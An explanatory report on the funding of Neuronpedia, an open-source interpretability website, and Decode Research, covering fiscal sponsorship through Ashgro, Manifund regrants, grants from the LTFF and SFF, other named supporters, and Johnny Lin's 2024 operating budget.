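# How Neuronpedia and Decode Research are funded

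## What are Neuronpedia and Decode Research, and who receives the money?

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website where researchers can browse the internal parts of AI models, read what each part seems to respond to, and test it on their own text. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup, created the site in 2023. Decode Research, a small nonprofit project, now builds and runs it. The site carries no advertising and, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), has "no method or plans for monetization", so its funding has to come from someone other than its users.

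Most of the money comes from donors. Decode has no charitable status of its own, so they pay Ashgro Inc., a Delaware charity that manages money for at most a couple of dozen AI safety projects. Ashgro's accounts include Decode's finances but don't show them separately.

### One feature on the site

Neuronpedia serves interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms those numbers layer by layer. A single neuron in the network often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers study the model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to break the model's internal activity into many separate features, few of them active at once.

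GPT2-Small, for example, is an old OpenAI model that researchers like because it takes little compute to study. At each layer, it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as 768 numbers. An SAE converts those numbers into activity levels for tens of thousands of features, nearly all of them zero. It is trained to rebuild the original numbers accurately from these levels while using few features. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for something a person can recognise.

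Feature 21474 at layer 9 of GPT2-Small, the running example in Neuronpedia's 2024 relaunch post, seems to represent Star Wars. Like every feature on the site, it has a feature dashboard, a page showing the texts that most activate the feature and related statistics. Those texts can mislead, because a feature whose strongest examples all mention Star Wars might respond to science fiction generally, or to invented names. So the dashboard also lets visitors test new sentences. Lin typed one about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and the feature activated on those names.

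The text box runs a trained model on an input, which is called inference and uses computing time on each request. A visitor can also enter a sentence and search about 300,000 GPT2-Small features for the ones that respond to it. Neuronpedia saves the results of these searches because a new search adds about ten seconds of loading time, and much more when the site's graphics processors (GPUs) are busy.

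Writing 300,000 descriptions by hand is impractical, so Neuronpedia relies on auto-interp, in which a language model writes a short explanation of what a feature responds to. In 2024 the model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Neuronpedia conceded in its relaunch post that the explanations were "not currently amazing". Dashboards and explanations are mostly one-off computing jobs, but live tests cost money for as long as the site offers them.

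### From a game to a research platform

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work for the neurons of GPT2-Small. Lin built it on data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team and on Neuroscope, a catalogue of neurons by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Neuronpedia soon became a game, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at the texts that activated a neuron and wrote an explanation of it. A language model then predicted the neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and a closer prediction earned a higher score.

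Neuronpedia announced at the time that players wrote more than 3,000 explanations during the test period. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) puts the total at over 10,000 and reports that about half scored higher than GPT-4's explanations. Both are Lin's own figures, and the scoring was automatic, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a researcher would find the explanation more useful.

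Lin came to think that the game served one narrow research question. In early 2024 he shut it down and turned Neuronpedia into a tool for researchers, on the advice of Joseph Bloom, who was then training SAEs as an independent researcher. Lin worked full-time on engineering and design, while Bloom helped with direction and product management. In March 2024 they added an interface that let other people's programs query the site. They compared the project to the databases that genomics laboratories share. They also acknowledged that SAEs might turn out to be a bad method, in which case they hoped the site would help people find that out sooner.

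Decode made Neuronpedia open source on March 31, 2025, after putting most new features on hold for two months to prepare. Anyone can now download the code and the data (over four terabytes), run a private copy, change it, or send improvements back. Lin explained that every collaboration with an outside research group had needed Decode's own engineers, and there were too few of them. He still expected Decode to do most of that work in the near term.

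Decode still needs funders after the release because it pays for the servers that run the public site, where a student can test a feature in a browser for free. If Decode ran out of money, the software and data would survive, but a private copy would need its own hardware and someone to maintain it.

By late 2026, Neuronpedia had expanded well beyond SAEs. It now covers models from GPT2-Small up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and hosts work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and several academic groups. Visitors can steer a model by strengthening or weakening a feature and see how the output changes. They can also graph the steps by which a model reached an answer, using a tool that came out of a 2025 project Anthropic ran through its fellowship program in collaboration with Decode. Another Anthropic method on the site translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences.

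Neuronpedia still publishes new material every month or two, judging by the dates of posts on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. The November 2026 post announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations, returning the site to its original subject.

### Who works at Decode Research

Decode Research, the organization behind the site, has always been tiny. When it applied for computing money on Manifund, a grantmaking website, it named three people: Bloom, who was a cofounder, Lin and Curt Tigges. MATS, on its page *Joseph Bloom*, lists Decode among the organizations that came out of its training program for AI safety researchers, and calls it an AI safety organization. The 2024 relaunch post had rejected that label for Neuronpedia, on the grounds that the site was still only testing whether it could speed up valuable research.

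Decode also maintains SAELens, a free software library for training and analysing SAEs. A researcher can train an SAE with SAELens and then put its features on Neuronpedia for others to look at. Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation lists Bloom, Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin as authors. Neuronpedia confirmed in January 2026 that the library and the website are "the same organization", so a gift to Decode may pay for either one. On its public donation page, Decode asks for money for "Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more" without dividing it between them.

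Of the three people in the Manifund application, only Lin is clearly still involved. He wrote the August 2026 post *Introducing: interp-engine*, about a new, faster program for running interpretability tools, and he is the only person listed on the homepage as running the site. Bloom now leads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and refers to Decode in the past tense. Tigges's current position is unclear. Chanin, the SAELens author, appears to be active. Several of the newest SAEs on the site are his, and he is thanked in the January 2026 post for work on the graph tool. But outside researchers also contribute SAEs, so this does not establish that Decode employs him.

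### How a donation reaches Decode

Ashgro is Decode's fiscal sponsor: a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status of its own. Many foundations will give only to registered charities, and setting one up is slow and expensive for a team of three. Ashgro's *FAQs* describe the usual arrangement, from which the path of a donation follows:

1. A donor who wants to support Decode pays Ashgro and names Decode as the purpose. If the donor pays US tax, the gift may be deductible.
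2. Ashgro keeps a percentage as its fee, typically between 5% and 10% of a project's revenue.
3. Ashgro holds the rest for Decode's use.
4. As Decode runs up costs, Ashgro pays them, and it handles the accounting, legal work and tax compliance.

Lawyers call this Model A. The project becomes legally part of the sponsor, and its leader usually becomes the sponsor's employee. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, the project's assets and debts belong to the sponsor. So Ashgro legally receives the money and owns it until it is spent.

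In a looser arrangement, known as Model C, the project remains a separate body and the sponsor makes grants to it. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives the example of an art therapy project that receives its funds as a grant and sends its sponsor a quarterly expense report. US charities must list their larger grants to other organizations in their tax returns, so a sizeable Model C grant would appear publicly with the recipient's name and the amount. Under Model A there is no grant to list, and Decode's costs are combined with Ashgro's own salaries, fees and software bills.

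Decode appears to be under Model A. Ashgro says only that it "generally" offers that model, which allows for exceptions, but its tax return for 2024 lists Decode among Ashgro's own programs and reports no grant to Decode.

### What Ashgro's tax returns reveal about Decode

Ashgro named nine projects in its 2023 Form 990, the public annual return of a US charity, and Decode was not among them. Intellispect reproduces the return. Decode therefore probably joined Ashgro in 2024, and any money Neuronpedia received before that, including its first grant through Manifund, must have reached it some other way.

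Ashgro's 2024 return is available through Siviq, a website that republishes charity tax data. Ashgro took in $4.24 million that year and spent $2.67 million. Decode appears once, in a list of 15 "other programs" that together spent $960,441. The average of about $64,000 per program is not a reliable estimate of Decode's spending, because the programs are as different as a YouTube channel, a research group and a website with its own GPUs.

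On Form 990, a charity separately describes its three largest programs by expenses. Decode was not among the three that Ashgro described for 2024. The smallest of those, a research group called Orthogonal, spent $339,757. If Ashgro ranked its projects correctly, Decode spent no more than that through Ashgro that year. This rough limit is inferred from the form's layout and covers only spending. Decode may have received much more and kept it for later. Ashgro ended the year with $2.9 million that donors had restricted to particular purposes, and the return doesn't break this down by project.

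Public donor records don't show which contributions to Ashgro were meant for Decode or Neuronpedia either. Ashgro had to give the tax authorities a schedule of its large contributors, but every name and amount is blacked out in the public version. Grantable's *Ashgro Inc* profile, which draws on the tax returns of organizations that gave money to Ashgro, lists 13 grants from seven funders for 2023 and 2024, worth about $2.9 million. None of the grant descriptions mentions Decode or Neuronpedia.

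The largest grant, $1,176,285 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, is described as "General Nonprofit Support". Another $425,582 came from Vanguard Charitable and is described only as for the "recipient's exempt purpose". Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts that people give money to and later recommend grants from. For these grants, the tax record lists the organization that manages the account, not the donor. Some of this money may have been for Decode, or all of it may have gone to Ashgro's other projects.

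Manifund's parent charity, Manifold for Charity, made five grants to Ashgro in those two years. It did name the project for each grant, and all five were for other groups.

At Ashgro's usual fee rates, a $100,000 grant to Decode would leave between $90,000 and $95,000 to spend. The exact rate depends on a project's size, staffing and complexity, and Ashgro publishes only the typical range. So any grant that a funder reports as paid to Decode through Ashgro is probably somewhat larger than the sum Decode could use.

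Charity Navigator lists Ashgro under the wrong name, *Sangro Inc*, on a page that has Ashgro's mission statement and tax number. A donor who searches the site for "Ashgro" may miss it, so searching for the tax number, 88-4232889, is safer.

Ashgro gives project leaders an online portal where they can check how much funding they have left. A donor who wanted to know Decode's own balance would have to ask Lin or Ashgro.

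## What did Manifund's regrantors pay for, and why?

Manifund gave Neuronpedia its first grant through regranting, a system in which chosen individuals, called regrantors, each get a budget of donors' money to grant at their own discretion. Manifund publishes the regrantor's name and reasons, the recipient and the amount. Its staff check every grant before paying it and can veto it, although they promise to "strongly defer" to the regrantor. Regrantors may fund their own projects, but Manifund examines these more closely.

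For its 2025 program, Manifund gave each regrantor at least $100,000 and described the typical grant as $5,000 to $50,000, made quickly to a young project. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects so far, totaling $5.1 million.

Four projects on Manifund involve Neuronpedia, Decode or Joseph Bloom:

| Project | Date | Amount | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | July 2023 | $2,500 | Recorded by Manifund |
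| Bloom's independent research (not Neuronpedia's income) | Summer 2023 | $51,400, including $25,000 from a regrantor | Recorded by Manifund |
| Gemma Scope dashboards | Between July 2024 and August 2025 | Unknown | None |
| SAELens and other Decode projects | August 2025 | $6,800 | Recorded by Manifund |

### The first $2,500

Neuronpedia was still a game when Lin asked for money on Manifund in 2023. Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund and had a regrantor budget, gave the project $2,500 that July as a retroactive grant, a payment for work already done.

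Chen's reasons, posted on Manifund, were mostly about the website and Lin, who built it. Chen thought the site was polished and expressed a complicated idea well, and felt more confident judging web apps than most other things. Lin had built a working demo before asking for funding and had a long record of releasing useful apps. Chen wanted people like Lin to work on software that would help AI go well.

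Chen was much less sure about the idea itself. Chen wasn't sure the game was fun enough to spread on its own, and had "an even weaker sense" of whether it would be useful for technical AI safety. Chen invited regrantors with a technical safety background to comment, but none gave an assessment on the project page.

Anton Makiievskyi, a donor who volunteered for Manifund, raised the same point. He enjoyed the game but couldn't see how naming neurons helped safety, and asked why the network couldn't explain itself. Lin replied that he was "by no means an expert" but hoped that lessons from small models would carry over to large ones, where researchers might, for example, find the neurons involved in violent actions and reduce their influence. He added that GPT-4 was already writing explanations, but he wanted human players because its explanations weren't very good. He also accepted that single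 neurons might be the wrong thing to study.

Chen guessed that three to four weeks of software engineering at that quality would cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the market, so the $2,500 grant covered between an eighth and a quarter of that. Lin withdrew the full $2,500. The transactions in Manifund's *Johnny Lin* profile include no other income.

### Bloom's separate grant

Bloom raised money on Manifund for his own research that same summer, before he began working with Lin. The regrantor Marcus Abramovitch gave $25,000. Dylan Mavrides then added $25,000 of his own money, which brought the project to its minimum funding goal, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. Six smaller gifts added $1,400, and Bloom's account history shows that he withdrew the full $51,400.

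For this project, Bloom studied small AI models that learn tasks, such as moving around a grid, from recorded examples. He wanted to find out how these models represent their goals, hoping this would help people predict or prevent misaligned behavior in more capable systems. Four months in, he told his funders on Manifund that he had published one post on manipulating a model's representation of its goal and co-written another on how a language model stores spelling. But the work had gone more slowly than he expected, other people's progress had made some of it redundant, and he didn't feel he could claim to have "moved the needle".

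Neither 2023 grant was for work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but these had meanwhile begun to look far more promising. Bloom asked Abramovitch and Mavrides whether he could switch to SAEs, and they agreed. Neel Nanda, his supervisor at MATS, also supported the change. Bloom wrote a software library for training SAEs, then released it with a set of SAEs for GPT2-Small. Lin put the SAEs on Neuronpedia, which produced about 295,000 dashboards and started his collaboration with Bloom.

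The switch also made Bloom's work more expensive. He estimated that training a dozen SAEs on GPT2-Small would cost at least about $400, and that his $10,000-a-year computing budget might be two to five times too small. Decode's next Manifund project was for work on much larger models.

### Forty million dashboards for Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope is a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind (2024) released it on July 31, 2024, listed Nanda as one of its makers, and thanked Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges of Neuronpedia for their help. Decode then applied for funding on Manifund to generate 40 million feature dashboards for these SAEs, each with an auto-interp explanation. Decode had already made about 20% of the dashboards.

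The grant was to pay for Neuronpedia pages with automated explanations of model features. On one finished page, for feature 11526 at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, a bot asked GPT-4o-mini for an explanation and got "phrases related to funding and support for research projects". Decode promised to spend the whole grant on computing. Other funders had supported Decode, but none had given money for this task. Lin and his colleagues thought the project was very unlikely to fail unless the price of computing suddenly rose tenfold.

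How much they received is unknown. The application mentions a "pre-agreed" amount without a figure. Nanda commented below it that Nanda had suggested they apply and expected to fund at least part of the project. But the donations listed in Manifund's *Neel Nanda* profile don't include any to this project. The list appears to be complete, because the deposits minus the donations equal the $69,225 balance shown. So if Nanda paid, the money came from outside that account.

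Manifund's list of individual regrants from April 2025 to June 2026 has no grant for the dashboards, and the 2023 and 2024 tax records show no grant for Decode from Manifund's parent charity to Ashgro. Another donor may have paid, or Manifund may have sent the money directly to someone at Decode. It's also possible that the funding was arranged privately, or that it never came.

Outsiders can't calculate the cost per dashboard without knowing the grant amount. If the grant was for the remaining 32 million dashboards, each $10,000 would come to about 0.03 cents per dashboard, including its explanation. This conversion rate doesn't indicate how much Decode paid.

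The date is also uncertain. Lin discussed the application with Chen after Gemma Scope became public and while Tigges was still on the team, so the date falls between the end of July 2024 and August 2025.

Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had encouraged Decode to seek charitable money for work that would make Gemma Scope, a release from Nanda's own employer, more useful. Google could presumably have afforded the computing. But the dashboards are free for anyone to use, and Nanda had helped build Gemma Scope and was well placed to know that researchers would want them. Manifund's rules allow much closer connections than this, and Nanda's job was public on the site, so donors could take it into account.

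Chen supported the application but called the write-up "a bit sparse". Chen thought that was acceptable for a team with a good record and a very specific task, but asked Decode to publish the dashboards and link to them when they were done. Lin apologized and explained that he had kept the description vague in case Google DeepMind didn't want details revealed, then realized this was unnecessary because Gemma Scope was already public. He added details and links and promised an update on completion. More than a year later, the project page still had no update.

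### A smaller grant for SAELens

Nanda's account does show one payment for Decode's work, $6,800 in August 2025 for a project submitted by David Chanin, who co-wrote SAELens. Nanda had asked Chanin to apply and covered the full request. Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects* gives the reasons. Nanda admired Lin's engineering, but Tigges, the main person at Decode with a research background, had decided to leave. Chanin had done research that Nanda liked and could fill the gap.

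With Chen's $2,500, this brings the grants Manifund records for Neuronpedia and Decode to $9,300, excluding any money for the Gemma Scope dashboards.

### Does Neuronpedia show that regranting works?

Lin closed the original Neuronpedia page around September 2025. It still showed an old request for $250,000, which he thought might confuse donors. He also thanked Manifund's team for being the site's first donors, and Chen replied that it was "one of my most prescient grants".

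The following year Manifund cited the grant when raising money for its 2026 regranting program, for which it wanted at least $2 million and preferably $5 million. Manifund argued that because giving is "hits-based", "a few successes can prove the value of our program". It presented six successes, with Neuronpedia and Bloom sharing third place. Staff had asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic AI tool, to rank all past regrants by how well they had turned out, and then used its top five and its eighth.

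These six grants aren't typical. In 2023 alone, Manifund funded 27 technical AI safety projects for $1.57 million, and most of them aren't among the six. The argument can still hold if one grant does enough good to justify the cost of the whole program, even if others achieved nothing. But the successes then have to be worth more than everything Manifund spent, and the grants must have helped cause them.

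Manifund has tried to estimate the return on early donations to Timaeus, a research group that received $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors in 2023. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* treats early donors like investors in a startup. It compares the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 with a $32 million share of a much larger grant in 2026, and calculates a 53-fold return. By that measure, the $143,000 would now be "worth" $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund gives as its entire regranting budget to date.

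There is no such calculation for Neuronpedia. If its $2,500 had also grown 53-fold, it would be worth $132,500, or about 2.5% of that budget. Adding Abramovitch's $25,000 for Bloom at the same multiple would bring the figure to about $1.5 million. So by Manifund's measure, the argument rests mainly on Timaeus, and Neuronpedia adds little. The measure is also strange for a charity, since it counts how much money a group later raised. Later funders may have shared Chen's enthusiasm without having a better answer to Chen's doubt about safety.

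Manifund lists several larger funders that did follow: the Long-Term Future Fund, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A small public grant can help a project get this kind of support. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* argues that this happened with Timaeus, because its regrantors' published reasons were useful evidence when it applied for more funding.

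Neuronpedia probably would not have failed without Chen's $2,500 grant, which paid for a demo that already existed. Lin soon had approval for a separate $25,000 grant from a funder identified only as "EV". By February 2024 he had used up all his funding, was paying for the site himself, and was replacing the game that Chen had paid for. Chen still deserves credit for spotting Lin early.

In an earlier Manifund review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson looked for early-stage projects that needed money quickly, opportunities that a large foundation might miss, and uses of a regrantor's special expertise. Neuronpedia was certainly early-stage, and Chen knew web apps, but a retroactive grant is an odd fit for a project that needs money quickly.

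The case for Bloom's grant is better. The grant helped pay for six months of full-time research, during which he learned to train SAEs and wrote the software to do it. His funders also let him drop the original plan when something better came along, which a more bureaucratic funder might not have done. Manifund still claims a little too much. It leaves out Mavrides, who gave as much as the regrantor did, and it credits the grant with Bloom's work on Gemma Scope, which came out a year later. By then the six months were long over, and Bloom had received another six months of funding from Lightspeed Grants.

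Manifund also argues that regrantors find opportunities through personal contacts that professional grantmakers lack. This fits Nanda, who asked Decode to apply both times, but not Chen, who responded to an application that Lin had posted publicly. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker, another regrantor, reports expecting a private network to be an advantage but finding it "largely unimportant", with only two grants coming from asking contacts or from private knowledge.

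## Which other funders have supported the work, and with how much?

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended a $133,000 grant to Decode, the largest whose amount is public. For most of the other funders outside Manifund, only the names are known.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Who is the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund (Austin Chen) | July 2023 | $2,500 | Recorded by the funder |
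| "EV" | Summer 2023 | $25,000 | Stated by the recipient |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | 2024 | Unknown | Recipient names the funder |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | Lin applied in February 2024 | Unknown | Manifund names the funder |
| SFF (money from Jaan Tallinn) | Second half of 2024 | $133,000 | Recorded by the funder, as a recommendation |
| Manifund (Gemma Scope dashboards) | Between July 2024 and August 2025 | Unknown | Application only, payment unconfirmed |
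| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | By March 2025 | Unknown | Recipient names the funder |
| Manifund (Neel Nanda) | August 2025 | $6,800 | Recorded by the funder |
| Open Philanthropy | By 2026 | Unknown | Recipient names the funder |
| Anthropic | By 2026 | Unknown, and possibly not money | Recipient names the funder |

The known amounts add up to $167,300. The real total is almost certainly higher, since several of these funders usually make grants much larger than Manifund's.

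### The "EV" grant and the gap that followed

Soon after Chen's grant, the regrantor Joel Becker congratulated Lin on Manifund on "being approved for a grant from EV" and asked how this changed his request. Lin indicated the amount in his reply, saying he now needed $25,000 less. Neither of them spelled out "EV".

Two funders used those initials. Effective Ventures was then the legal home of EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds connected to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Emergent Ventures is a grant program run by the economist Tyler Cowen.

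Lin's later description fits Effective Ventures better than Emergent Ventures. When he released the game to the public, he said that a three-month grant from an EA fund was about to run out and that the fund had asked for a final report. Emergent Ventures isn't an EA fund, but Effective Ventures was the fiscal sponsor of EA Funds, according to *May 2023 to March 2024*, a report on the LTFF's grants (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

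Becker's wording is a reason for doubt, because people do say a grant came "from EV" when they mean Emergent Ventures, whereas someone funded by an EA fund would usually name the fund rather than the charity behind it. Neuronpedia would also have suited Emergent Ventures, which backs individuals with unusual projects. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 26th cohort* (2023) includes a 16-year-old with a children's literacy app and two founders using AI to speed up government permits. Emergent Ventures announces its winners by name, so a listing for Lin would settle the question.

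The LTFF is the most obvious EA fund to have paid. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list its awards from May 2023 to April 2024, but none names Lin or is for exactly $25,000. The LTFF could still have paid, because 13 recipients asked it not to report their grants at all. Or the money could have come from another EA fund.

Lin may have had two grants, one from each funder abbreviated "EV". In February 2024 he mentioned "previous short-term grants" that included Manifund's $2,500, and offered details on request. Effective Ventures seems the more likely funder overall, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

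Lin was already paying some server and other bills himself before the three-month grant ended. He was open to selling equity, though he doubted that an AI safety game would beat the stock market. By February 9, 2024, Neuronpedia had used up its funding, and Lin was covering the costs himself while working more than 70 hours a week. He had applied to the LTFF and to OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants a few days earlier and hadn't heard back from either.

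### The Long-Term Future Fund

Later in 2024, Lin announced on Manifund that the LTFF had funded Neuronpedia. He didn't give the amount, and the LTFF's published list has no grant under the names Lin, Neuronpedia or Decode.

One anonymous LTFF grant closely fits Lin's project. In March 2024 the fund awarded $275,000 for "stipend, compute, and contractor costs for an AI interpretability research platform for LLMs", according to Zhang and colleagues. Lin had applied the month before. On Manifund, he was asking for $250,000 for a project called "Open Interpretability Platform", to pay for his living costs and taxes, servers and contractors.

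The description and timing suggest that this was probably Neuronpedia's grant, but they don't confirm it, so the table lists the amount as "unknown". The LTFF was also funding other people to build interpretability tools, including $50,000 to Bryce Meyer and $35,000 to Sviatoslav Chalnev, and one of its unreported grants could have been Lin's instead. It would also be slightly odd for Lin to ask for anonymity and then announce the funding publicly. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, suspected that some grantees asked for anonymity just because having their funding sources made public can be annoying.

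If the match is right, the LTFF's grant to Neuronpedia is larger than all the known amounts combined and is the largest on the LTFF's list for that period, ahead of $272,800 for Apart Research.

A second LTFF grant would have been harder to get, because the fund announced in the same report that it would be stricter with applications in mechanistic interpretability, the field Neuronpedia serves. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that other funders and employers had become interested in the field, largely because of recent progress, and that a higher bar would encourage people to work on other approaches to AI safety. They called the change "mild/moderate" and were still broadly optimistic about the research.

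Some of that progress came from LTFF grantees Hoagy Cunningham and Aidan Ewart, who helped supply the first SAE features on Neuronpedia. Zhang, who disclaimed any expertise, thought this work on SAEs was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed with Zhang's description and considered Anthropic's SAE work much more valuable than the independent researchers' work. Zhang found this plausible but wasn't fully convinced.

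Excitement about SAEs brought more researchers to Decode's website, but it also gave the LTFF a reason to leave the field to richer funders. It is unknown whether Decode applied again. EA Funds' *Grants Database* covers 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025, and it should include any later grant to Decode unless Decode asked to be left out.

EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that the LTFF no longer accepts applications or donations, so it can't fund Decode again. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives several reasons for the closure. Many other grantmakers had entered AI safety since 2017, and the fund's managers had other work they thought was more valuable. Some of the grants that the writer, a fund manager, liked best, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, also created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective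 Altruism, which now runs EA Funds.

In August 2026 Lowe Lundin announced a successor to the LTFF in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The new fund will receive about a quarter of the LTFF's remaining money. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, for individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with new projects. Decode could plausibly apply for money to build a new tool, but a request to keep a three-year-old website running would be a worse fit.

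The LTFF managers will oversee how up to three-quarters of the remaining money is given out, mainly through Lightcone Commons. This new joint funding round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million the first time. It isn't limited to new projects in the same way, so it may be the better option for Decode.

### SFF's $133,000

SFF doesn't make most of its grants itself. It organizes rounds in which a group of evaluators, called recommenders, advise a wealthy donor, usually Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. For the 2024 round, twelve recommenders used SFF's "S-Process", short for "Simulation Process":

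1. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization. For example, someone might value Decode's first $50,000 highly and see little use for anything beyond $150,000.
2. The recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them.
3. Tallinn enters similar estimates of how much he wants to rely on each recommender.
4. Software uses all these estimates to simulate many ways of dividing the money. Tallinn can then adjust the final amounts.

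The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $133,000 for "General support of Decode Research", with Ashgro as the receiving charity. General support isn't tied to a particular task, so Decode could spend it on salaries or servers as well as new features.

Six recommenders in the Main Track accounted for $86,000 of the total. The other $47,000 came from the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose estimates are the average of everyone's. Two smaller groups of recommenders, which focused on freedom and fairness, gave Decode nothing.

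This second amount helps show how widely the recommenders liked Decode. SFF designed the S-Process to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so one recommender could have been responsible for the $86,000. A single person has less influence on the simulated recommender's allocation. Decode received 2.8% of that allocation, compared with 0.7% of the Main Track's, which suggests fairly broad support. But SFF's announcement doesn't give reasons for individual grants, and three of the six Main Track recommenders are anonymous.

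Decode's grant was close to the median of about $143,500 for the 80 recommendations SFF listed in the round. Among other research groups that used Ashgro, Timaeus received $343,000 and Apart Research received $294,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $20,000 in parentheses next to Decode's total of $133,000. This is a Speculation Grant, which SFF can pay before the recommenders finish. The $20,000 appears to be an advance on the $133,000 rather than additional money, because SFF explains in a footnote that it deducts the Speculation Grant if it is smaller than the final recommendation.

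The 2024 figures fit the same rule. The 80 recommended totals, without the amounts in parentheses, add up to $19.01 million, which SFF reports as the total recommended. SFF says $3.99 million of that had already gone out as Speculation Grants. It separately counts money on top of the recommendations, and only for organizations whose Speculation Grant was larger than their final recommendation. So Decode should have received $20,000 early and another $113,000 after the round, before Ashgro's fee.

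According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, applicants generally need a Speculation Grant to be sure of a place in the round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds got one. The grant therefore isn't a sign of special enthusiasm for Decode.

SFF also warned that some of its recommended grants might never be made, for example if they were too difficult to arrange. Decode probably received at least part of the money, since Lin thanked SFF in March 2025 for an especially important contribution to Neuronpedia.

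Decode isn't on SFF's 2025 list, although SFF recommended $34.33 million that year, far more than in 2024. Decode may have applied unsuccessfully or not applied at all. SFF doesn't renew grants automatically, and its recommenders change from round to round.

SFF held another round in 2026. Applications for the main part closed on April 22, and SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September. It is unknown whether Decode applied or received anything.

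### Supporters without a known amount

The evidence that OpenAI funded Neuronpedia is indirect. Manifund named Superalignment Fast Grants, OpenAI's grant program for research on controlling very capable AI systems, among Neuronpedia's later funders. Lin had applied to the program during the funding gap.

Manifund was probably right about the OpenAI grant, since it knows the project well and named the exact program, but it gave no amount. Lin has been less specific. When Neuronpedia became open source, he thanked "OpenAI's Superalignment Team", but the help he described in that post was data, code and informal advice from William Saunders, so the thanks don't establish that OpenAI paid anything. The list of supporters on Neuronpedia's 2026 homepage doesn't include OpenAI, but it ends with "and others" and also leaves out SFF.

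There is better evidence that AISTOF, a pooled fund for AI safety grants, was a funder. Lin thanked it in March 2025, and both Neuronpedia and Manifund have since named it. AISTOF makes grants, so its support was very likely money. None of the three gives an amount or a date.

Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, is on Neuronpedia's homepage, but Lin did not mention it when thanking contributors in March 2025. The simplest explanation is that its support came later, but Lin named only "some" of the important contributors, so an earlier grant is possible.

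Some of Open Philanthropy's money may also have reached Neuronpedia through the LTFF. Open Philanthropy had matched other people's donations to the LTFF at two to one, as Zhang and colleagues report, and the match was fully used by early 2024. Coefficient Giving's grants database is the best place to look for the amount of any separate grant to Decode or Ashgro.

Anthropic's support is the hardest to classify, because Anthropic is also one of Neuronpedia's main collaborators. Five of the nine releases featured on the Neuronpedia homepage come from Anthropic or its fellowship program. "Supported by" could therefore mean a grant, payment for building a particular tool, free use of Anthropic's models, or just its researchers' time.

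Google DeepMind made two of the nine featured releases, but Neuronpedia doesn't list it as a supporter. Contributing research evidently isn't enough to be listed, so Anthropic, which is listed, probably provided something more. Credits for its models would be a natural contribution, since Neuronpedia needs language models to write explanations, but there is no direct evidence of what Anthropic gave or how much it was worth.

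## What were donors asked to pay for, and what does the service cost?

Lin published his most detailed budget in February 2024, when he had used up his earlier grants and was turning Neuronpedia from a game into a research tool. On his Manifund project page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he asked for $250,000 to keep the site running for a year. There doesn't seem to be a later public budget, so this is still the best guide to Neuronpedia's costs, though the site has since far outgrown it.

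### The 2024 budget

Lin listed four costs, all of them his own estimates:

| Cost | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local taxes | | $90,000 |
| Servers and databases | $3,000 to $5,000 | $36,000 to $60,000 |
| Contractors, possibly an intern, and other help | $3,000 | $36,000 |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000 to $7,000 | $60,000 to $84,000 |
| Total | | $222,000 to $270,000 |

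The $250,000 request falls near the middle of this range. Lin wrote that it would cover February 2023 to February 2024, but he probably meant 2024 to 2025, since he was writing in February 2024.

Servers and databases account for about 15% to 24% of the total. Lin's taxes and living costs come to $150,000 to $174,000, so donors would mainly have been paying for one engineer's time. This is normal for software. Lin was doing all of the coding, design, bug fixing and grant applications himself.

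The $90,000 tax figure may be too high. It is 36% of $250,000, which suggests that Lin counted the whole grant as personal income, but self-employed people can usually deduct business costs such as servers and contractors. Lin thought the bill might be even higher because he would be taxed as self-employed. Donations now go through Ashgro, which would keep $12,500 to $25,000 of a $250,000 grant at its usual rates. Lin would still owe tax on any salary.

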